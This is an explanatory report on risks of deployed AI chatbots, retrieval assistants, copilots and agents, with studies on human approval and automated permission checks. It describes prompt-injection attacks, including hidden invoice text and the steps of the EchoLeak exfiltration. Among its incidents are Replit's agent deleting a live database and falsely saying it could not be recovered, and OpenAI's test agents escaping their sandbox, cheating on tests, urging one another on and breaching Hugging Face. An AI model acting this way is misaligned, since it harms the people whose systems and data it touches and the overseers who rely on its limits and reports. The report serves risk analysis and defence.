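Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, show how a retrieval assistant can combine real sources into a false claim. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". According to the judgment in LG München I (2026), the overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, unanswered phone calls and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The system had mixed in information about other companies. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that none of the linked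 pages connected those companies to the publisher.

The publisher and a sister company complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred them to an online form. On 24 February, it asked for more information. On 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop spreading most of the disputed claims.

German law had protected search engines from direct liability for the pages they list. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court did not extend this protection to AI overviews because people can use the internet without them, unlike search results, and because they contain new statements composed by Google's own system. The court also found that Google could not claim it had no way to investigate, since it could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, according to PPC Land's *google loses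 host privilege for ai overviews on three grounds in munich*.

Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed because the overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. Techdirt also objects that people click on links less often when a summary appears, and that an invented connection has no source to check. The ruling is an interim injunction and Google said it would appeal, so the law is not settled. Vetrugno nevertheless sees a trend, citing a Hamburg court that applied similar principles to a chatbot's fabrication in 2025.

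#### Files that too many people can open

An accurate retrieval assistant can still cause harm by showing employees files they were not meant to see. Company assistants usually search with the permissions of the person who asks, so they show only what that person could already open. But many organisations have files open to far more people than anyone intended. A manager may have put a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can read, and it went unnoticed because nobody knew where to look.

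A retrieval assistant removes this accidental protection. An employee who asks how much the company spends on its finance team might get a list of salaries, with a link to the file, because the assistant correctly followed access rules that were wrong. The remedy is to correct the rules before switching the assistant on, or to let it search only folders that someone has reviewed. Huang had this kind of exposure in mind when he objected to AWS's label "no agency".

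#### Instructions hidden in documents

A retrieval assistant also reads text that strangers wrote. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates commands from information. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the system will later read. For example, a hotel could add an instruction to its invoice, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to describe the price as within company limits. The employee would not see the instruction, and if the assistant followed it, the summary would say the price was within limits even if it wasn't.

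In that case a person still has to believe the output. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the company Aim Security discovered in 2025, did not depend on anyone being deceived. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" attack of this kind on a product in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how several ordinary features combined:

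1. An outsider sent an email containing hidden instructions to someone in the organisation.
2. Copilot retrieved the email as possible background for its work.
3. The model followed the instructions and gathered other data that the user could access.
4. It encoded the data in a request to an outside address, where the attacker could read it.

Each feature is useful by itself. Copilot has to read emails and company files to answer questions about them, and many applications load images or links from the internet. Together, these features made it possible to send data out through an assistant that only reads. This weakens the assumption that a system with read-only access cannot affect anything outside itself.

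Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it in its own service and reported no known attacks on customers. A related flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's deep research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that would leak the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own security software might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

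Developers can block requests to unknown addresses, keep outside emails away from confidential files and train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Google reported that no indirect prompt injection succeeded in its tests of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Attackers can keep trying new wording after the tests are over, so blocking requests to unknown addresses is still worthwhile, particularly for agents, which may act on hidden instructions.

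### Over-reliance on copilots

A copilot puts its output directly into the user's work. An employee who reads a chatbot's answer about an expense claim still has to write the claim, but a copilot drafts it in the form, and the employee only has to click to accept it. Over-reliance means accepting such output without checking it enough. This happens easily because checking a draft takes effort and usually finds no errors.

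In programming, the result can be insecure code that the user believes is safe. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to think it was secure. *Lost at C* (2022), by Sandoval and colleagues, was more reassuring. Among 58 student programmers, those with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Both experiments used early models and were too small to be conclusive.

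A larger and more recent experiment found no evidence that AI assistance makes code harder to maintain. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other developers then extended the code without AI, not knowing how it had been written. There was no significant difference between the AI-assisted and unassisted code in how long this work took or in the quality of the result. The study did not measure whether the code was secure.

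Better models differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, as well as the number. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Sol as a coding agent, it scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one set of questions because its answers more often left out key facts. Omissions are harder to catch than a wrong line of code, which a programmer can test, because the user has to know enough to notice that something is missing.

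#### Loss of skill

That knowledge may itself decline. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The engineers who had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Those with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

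How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Engineers who asked it to explain concepts scored much better than those who just had it write the code. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would persist over months of work.

Skilled people may lose some of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctor still decides what to remove, so the system resembles a copilot, although it doesn't use a language model. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did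 not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

Shen and Tamkin's study provides stronger evidence of cause, while the Polish study is closer to ordinary work. Neither implies that every lost skill matters. Forgetting how to fill in an expense form would probably matter little, but the loss is serious when people need the skill to check the copilot's output, as in finding programming errors, or to work when the copilot is unavailable.

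### Whether a system that only answers is low-risk

A system that cannot act can still cause harm when people follow its advice, although scales of autonomy tend to make such a system look safe. A travel-policy assistant's mistakes usually do little harm, because the employee loses a little money or time and can correct them. Mistakes about health can be much more serious. If a chatbot convinces someone that their chest pain is indigestion, they may not call an ambulance.

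Bean and colleagues (2026) tested medical advice from language models in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

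Much of the knowledge was lost in conversation. Participants left out symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from several. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions. Even so, a test of the model alone would have missed the problem. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, grades models' replies in 5,000 health conversations against doctors' criteria. It is more realistic than a medical exam, but it still doesn't measure what a patient does next.

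The Bean study shows that a system can pass demanding tests and still fail to help people, which is dangerous if they use it in place of a doctor. It doesn't show that chatbots made people's decisions worse, and even imperfect advice might be an improvement for someone with no access to a doctor.

Emotional dependence is an even harder problem, because it can arise when the chatbot says nothing false. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The experiment is therefore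 weak evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, though it gives reason to watch heavy users.

Training may make this problem worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may endorse a user's despair or delusion when a friend would object. Approval buttons don't protect against this, because the conversation is the product and the user approves of it. A travel-policy chatbot and a companion for isolated teenagers could both run on the same model with no tools, and would then have the same autonomy and permissions, but the companion would need far more careful testing.

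## Risks of systems that act

An employee who reads a wrong hotel limit can still check it before booking a room. An agent that acts on the same mistake enters the expense claim in the accounting system before anyone has read its output. Whoever finds the error then has to undo it, and may first have to work out what the agent did.

AWS points out that an agent can complete an unintended action before a person has time to step in, and that it may miss ambiguities and unwritten rules that would make an employee stop and ask. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. At one minute per action, a reviewer would have needed more than seven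 working weeks to check them all.

An agent can also do harm without malfunctioning. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, because its limits were unclear or its permissions too broad.

### Misunderstood goals and excess permissions

Instructions always leave something out. If an employee tells the expense agent to claim everything from the Munich trip, the agent might include a cinema ticket because the receipt arrived during the trip. A chatbot that misread the request would produce a list for the employee to correct, whereas the agent files the claim.

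Better models still make this kind of mistake. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

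Permissions determine how much damage a misunderstanding can do. The expense agent needs only to read receipts and create claims. To save time, an IT department might give it a finance clerk's account, which can also delete records and change the bank details for reimbursements. The extra permissions might go unnoticed until the agent finds two copies of a claim and, while tidying up, deletes both. With a narrower account, the same mistake would only have produced an error message. The clerk may have had those permissions for years without trouble, but the agent can process hundreds of claims overnight, far more than a clerk would.

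### Hidden instructions and false memories

Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous when the system can act. Hidden text in a hotel invoice might distort a retrieval assistant's summary, but it could make an expense agent file an inflated claim or, if the agent can use the clerk's account, send the reimbursement to the attacker's bank account. The attacker can do this without their own access to the company's systems by exploiting the agent's access.

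An agent's memory can prolong the effects of a successful attack. AWS warns that false information in long-term memory can corrupt an agent's decisions across many sessions and users. Suppose an attacker emails the agent to say that the hotel limit has risen to €250, and the agent saves this as a fact. It may then approve expensive rooms for months. Deleting the email would not help, because the agent no longer relies on it. The company would have to find the false entry, correct it and trace every claim it affected. The same problem can arise without an attacker if the agent misreads the real policy and saves its own error.

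### Errors that spread and work that nobody watches

When several agents share a job, each may receive only what the previous one passed on. Suppose the agent that reads receipts records €180.00 as €18,000. The agent that checks claims against the policy receives the figure without the receipt, finds a written reason for exceeding the limit and approves the claim. A third agent files it. Any of them might have caught the mistake by checking the receipt, but nothing prompted the second and third to look for it.

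Agents can pass each other goals as well as facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused its plan to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

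When an event starts the work instead of a person, there is one less chance to notice an error. If the finance system confirms each claim by email and attaches the receipt, the expense agent might mistake the confirmation for a new receipt and file a second claim, which would produce another confirmation and repeat the cycle. An employee who had started the work by hand would probably see the duplicates. If the loop starts at six on a Friday evening and runs once a minute, there will be nearly 3,800 claims by nine on Monday morning. A cap on claims per hour would limit the number of duplicates even with nobody in the office.

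The evidence for this last risk is weaker than for the others. The incidents below all began with a session or a test that people had set up.

### Compounding error

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and no step affects another, the probability that all of them succeed is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). It makes one error per 100 steps on average, but some runs have two or three and others have none.

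| Reliability per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 succeed | All 1,000 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table shows why an agent can look excellent in a short demonstration and fail at longer work. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same overall reliability.

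Real agents depart from the formula in several ways. First, their errors are correlated. Suppose an agent misreads the goal in 1% of tasks and gets every step of those tasks wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99%. Each step is still 99% reliable on average, yet the agent completes 99% of its 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% it would complete if errors were independent. Failures are therefore rarer, but much worse, because each failed task contains 100 wrong steps.

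Correlated errors also weaken automated checks. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss only 1%. But two copies of the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, and then the second review adds little.

An agent's early mistake remains in the text from which the model produces its next action, so it can lead to more mistakes. The error rate may then rise during a task, which is why correlation between errors does not always help an agent finish.

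Agents can also notice errors and repair them. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step and the agent corrects a share $c$ of its errors before they matter, the formula becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1 - c)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps completes about 61% of 100-step tasks if it repairs half its errors, and about 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Repairing errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them.

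Current results are hard to explain unless agents repair their mistakes or make very few. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. Work of that length must involve many steps, and an agent that got each step right 99% of the time but couldn't repair its mistakes would almost never finish. Mistakes are unusually easy to repair in programming, because an agent can run the code and see what fails. A payment to the wrong supplier, by contrast, may produce no error message, and noticing it later doesn't bring the money back. Even in software, METR thought in June that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

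The formula also treats all errors alike. Most of an agent's steps are searches and drafts that it can repeat, and a company can tolerate many mistakes in them but perhaps none in a step that deletes records. A buyer therefore can't learn much about the likely damage from an overall success rate.

### Documented incidents

#### Replit's agent deletes a database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted, and the agent wrote the software. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit*, the agent then deleted the live database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered.

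The agent could change both the program and the live data. Lemkin supervised it only through instructions in the conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. This nominally put a human in the loop, but the software still executed the agent's commands, so the freeze depended on the model following it.

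The simplest safeguard would have been to keep the agent away from the live database while it was developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development deleting live data "should never be possible". The company then began automatically separating development and live databases, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin recovered the data manually. According to NDTV, Masad also said that Replit had backups and could restore them with one click. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement, it could therefore have caused more lasting harm than the deletion.

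The missing separation between databases explains how the deletion was possible, without any theory about the agent's state of mind. News reports emphasized the agent's own explanation, in which it described panicking and destroying "months of work", although the project was nine days old. Such an account is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

#### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was much more serious. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were allowed to attack the software in their assigned tasks, inside isolated virtual computers. In most of the tests, they were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. But they could install software packages through a shared internal service that had internet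 access.

The agents turned the service into a message board and a route to the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they used it to enter Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for solutions to their test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

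Many of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they continued for days because, after reading about the test online, they believed it would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the extra intrusion did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's monitoring worked to some extent. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about related activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the package service and OpenAI resumed testing. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. The agents had a new board by 8 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, after another alert.

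A test environment with no route to the internet, even through a shared service, would have protected Hugging Face. A rule to stop the test after any unauthorised internet access would probably have ended the incident weeks earlier, because nobody would have had to recognise how serious the first signs were.

OpenAI also blames tasks that gave the agents no acceptable way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. As the agents used more reasoning effort, some tried increasingly risky methods. The persistence that lets an agent recover from a failed step can also lead it to treat a security limit as another obstacle to work around.

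#### Claude in a simulation that was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude had permission to attack simulated targets, so a model that believed this could attack a real company while doing what the testers had asked.

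Anthropic found the cases by searching records afterwards, so supervision during the tests had not been enough. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A network block outside the model, checked before each test, would have prevented all four cases, whatever Claude believed about its surroundings.

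In both sets of cases from 2026, developers had asked models to hack something, with safeguards reduced. The cases show what capable agents can do when containment fails, but not how often an ordinary expense agent causes harm. Replit's case is closer to everyday use and had a more ordinary cause.

### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community that publishes free security guidance. In December 2025, it released a list of ten risks for agentic applications, with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and names an incident for six of the ten risks.

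| Risk | What happens | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or false content redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the access that the agent has inherited | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a tool or outside agent that the system relies on | GitHub MCP exploit |
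| Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls does something nobody intended | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems | None |
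| Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts beyond its intended scope | Replit |

The list also includes risks beyond the mechanisms described above. For example, a well-designed expense agent could still cause harm if someone tampered with its currency converter or if it ran a faulty script it had written to rename receipts. Whether people can avoid approving harmful actions depends as much on how they supervise agents as on the agents themselves.

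The list covers accidents less thoroughly than attacks. It includes ambiguous instructions under tool misuse, and a cascade can start from an innocent fault, but most entries describe attacks. It has no separate entry for a misunderstood goal or for work that starts with nobody watching. That focus is reasonable for a security project, but a company that used only this list might prepare well for malicious invoices and still be poorly prepared for an agent that files a legitimate invoice twice.

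The categories also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify Replit's agent as rogue, a category they associate with misalignment and concealment. The deletion fits the category of excess permissions at least as well, and Replit responded by restricting access. The choice matters because different categories suggest different precautions. EchoLeak, their example of a hijacked goal, affected an assistant that mainly retrieved information, so goal hijacking, the first risk on the list, is not confined to agents.

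Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", although they name no incident for four of them. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided a clear example of agents spreading harmful goals to one another. It does not quite match the entry on communication between agents, which concerns forged or altered messages, because the messages in OpenAI's case were genuine, though the agents should not have been exchanging them.

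### Misaligned goals

Misalignment differs from a misunderstanding because a clearer instruction may not correct it. OpenAI found a mild form of misalignment in its own training, where some agents had received rewards after cheating on their tasks. Such rewards can reinforce cheating. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in came partly from a training run of this kind, and its agents were trying to pass a test by forbidden means. OpenAI's account of their behavior does not depend on a long-term plan against people.

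The larger worry is that a capable model might hide such a plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It also considers customers' use less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside Anthropic, where agents work on the company's own systems.

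Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement offers less reassurance about more capable models. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

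### Risks of the four kinds compared

For most companies, ordinary mistakes by systems with broad permissions are a more immediate concern than hidden plans. The table describes typical cases. "Speed" is the time between the system's error and the harm.

| | Typical failure | Route to harm | Speed | Reversibility | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Invents a fact or gives bad advice | A person believes it and acts | Depends on how soon the person acts | Easy to correct before the person acts; afterwards depends on the decision | The user, by checking elsewhere |
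| Retrieval assistant | Misreads a source, uses an old one or exposes a private file | A person relies on the answer, or data reaches the wrong people | Usually at the person's pace; a leak can take seconds | Wrong answers are easy to correct; leaked data is not | The user for wrong answers; administrators for leaks |
| Copilot | Drafts something plausible with an error or omission | A person accepts it into their work | From minutes to months, if the flaw stays hidden | Easy before submission, harder once others build on the work | The user before accepting; later reviewers |
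| Agent | Takes a wrong action, possibly many times | Directly, through its tools | Seconds | A draft claim is easy to withdraw; a payment or deletion may be permanent | Someone who is watching and has a working off-switch; otherwise only limits set in advance |

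## Whether human supervision makes agents safe

Companies that worry about an agent's mistakes usually keep a person involved, which helps only if that person notices the mistakes in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people should always keep some control. Later evidence suggests that giving people an approval button prevents much less harm than their argument requires.

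### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of a program's course the model determines:

| Level | What the model determines | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program only displays or passes on its output | Everything |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
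| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

To judge these levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research, and grouped them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with each level. Helpfulness and efficiency can grow too, but bring new risks. For fully autonomous agents, they found "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. They reached these conclusions by reasoning and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

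The argument has three premises:

1. Risk grows as people cede control.
2. People who keep control can prevent harm.
3. The benefits of agents do not require full autonomy.

Mitchell and colleagues defend the claim about risk at length, but their main support for the claim that people can prevent harm is an example from the Cold War. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the false alarm only by comparing different warning systems. Those people had a second source of information and a very strong reason to consult it, while someone clicking "approve" for the fortieth time in an afternoon may have neither.

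The paper is also unclear about which agents it opposes. The text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels requires only that it write and execute code. Every coding agent does that, even one whose user approves each command. An expense agent that files claims unattended all year counts only as a multi-step agent, because it uses tools that its developers supplied. The levels depend on who writes the program's steps, so a closely supervised agent can rank above one that nobody supervises. The definition in the text fits the argument better, because Mitchell and colleagues want to keep agents from overriding human control.

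### Risk and ceded control

If two agents have the same tools and tasks, the one with less supervision gives people fewer chances to catch an error, so in that sense risk grows as people cede control. But real products also differ in what they can access, how much is at stake and whether anyone can undo the result. One of the paper's examples is an agent that could drain a bank account because it is connected to the account. That connection is a permission, and the danger remains even when a user has to approve each payment, if the user is careless.

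A simple formula shows how these factors combine. If an agent attempts $N$ actions, the expected loss is

$$N \, p \, (1 - c) \, L$$

where $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $c$ is the share of harmful actions that supervision stops in time, and $L$ is the average loss from each one that gets through. Supervision affects $c$, while permissions and reversibility mostly affect $L$.

Suppose an agent files 1,000 taxi receipts of €12 each with nobody checking, and 1% are wrong. The company loses at most €120. Another agent prepares 1,000 supplier payments of €50,000 each and gets one wrong. Even if a careful reviewer checks every payment before it goes out and catches 90% of such errors, the expected loss is €5,000, over 40 times as much.

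The formula also shows why Feng and colleagues consider an agent that needs one simple approval about as risky as one that needs none. The two agents have the same $N$, $p$ and $L$ and differ only in $c$, which is zero for both if the user approves everything.

### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Anthropic measured something close to $c$ in a study published on 7 August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and approved the agent's requests as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

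Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that examines each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
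| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 13.6% of commands overall, but only 5% of those that auto mode missed. People therefore tended to miss the commands that the software missed, and adding a human check behind an automated one may help less than we would expect from the human success rate alone.

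Long sessions made the testers less careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

The testers' results may not carry over exactly to ordinary work. They were not protecting their own code, so they had less reason to care, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The study also looked only at how people approve single commands. In ordinary use, people approve nearly all such requests but reject many of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they may supervise better when they see a whole piece of work. But a user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

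#### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings. If people kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would contain more harm even if approval worked well.

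Two outside companies attacked auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, although it newly missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

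Trajectory Labs tested 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, and attacks tailored to the newer models might succeed more often.

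#### Objections

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent work for longer. It also designed the comparison and built the system that performed best. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode did not check file edits.

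The programmer Simon Willison, who wrote about the study on his weblog, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package could come with instructions to download some model files before running its tests. The download command would look routine, but the program it fetched would steal whatever data it could find. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

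Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August and announced on 22 October that most of its other apps would follow the next week on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Large enterprise customers could at first choose whether to switch it on. The published tests cover only Claude Code, and an agent that sends emails or fills in expense claims can do harm that looks nothing like a destructive command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with Anthropic's results if people ask for few such reviews and take each one seriously, but the experiment did not test occasional approvals.

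### Taking over when automation fails

Supervisors may also have to do the work themselves when the system can't. The pooled analysis behind the lumberjack effect combined 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better at higher degrees of automation, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to be worse for those who had had more automation, with a correlation of −0.34. People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on.

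The damage was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A retrieval assistant that finds the hotel limit leaves the employee to decide what to claim. An agent that decides and files the claim takes away the employee's practice in making that decision. If the agent stops working after two years, the finance department may have nobody who remembers how to handle a bill for two guests.

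Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a similar pattern in simulated air traffic control. When the software failed to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, participants who had been using less automation were faster to resolve it themselves.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings carry over to complex workplaces, but they consider the selection of the 18 studies reasonable. None of this research involved language-model agents, and people have more time to recover when an expense agent fails than when an aircraft is on a collision course. Still, the experiments count against the common plan of having an agent do all the work and expecting an employee who no longer does it to step in when the agent fails.

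### What constant approval costs

Whether agents can deliver their benefits without full autonomy depends on how much time and effort the remaining supervision takes. If the expense agent takes 60 actions to sort out a long trip and the employee needs 15 seconds to read each request, approval takes 15 minutes, which may be longer than filling in the form. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that each routine request may also make people less attentive to the next one. Tiredness could explain some of that drop, but an agent that asks about everything could easily get worse supervision than one that asks only about payments.

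Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, since keen users may have been the first to adopt it. But fewer interruptions plausibly help, and agents at Anthropic spend most of their interactive sessions waiting for people.

Supervision can also make the result worse, for example when a user misunderstands complex material and introduces errors. This is one of two exceptions that Feng and colleagues allow for level 5 agents. The other is a closed environment such as a simulation, although the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers need to verify that the environment is closed.

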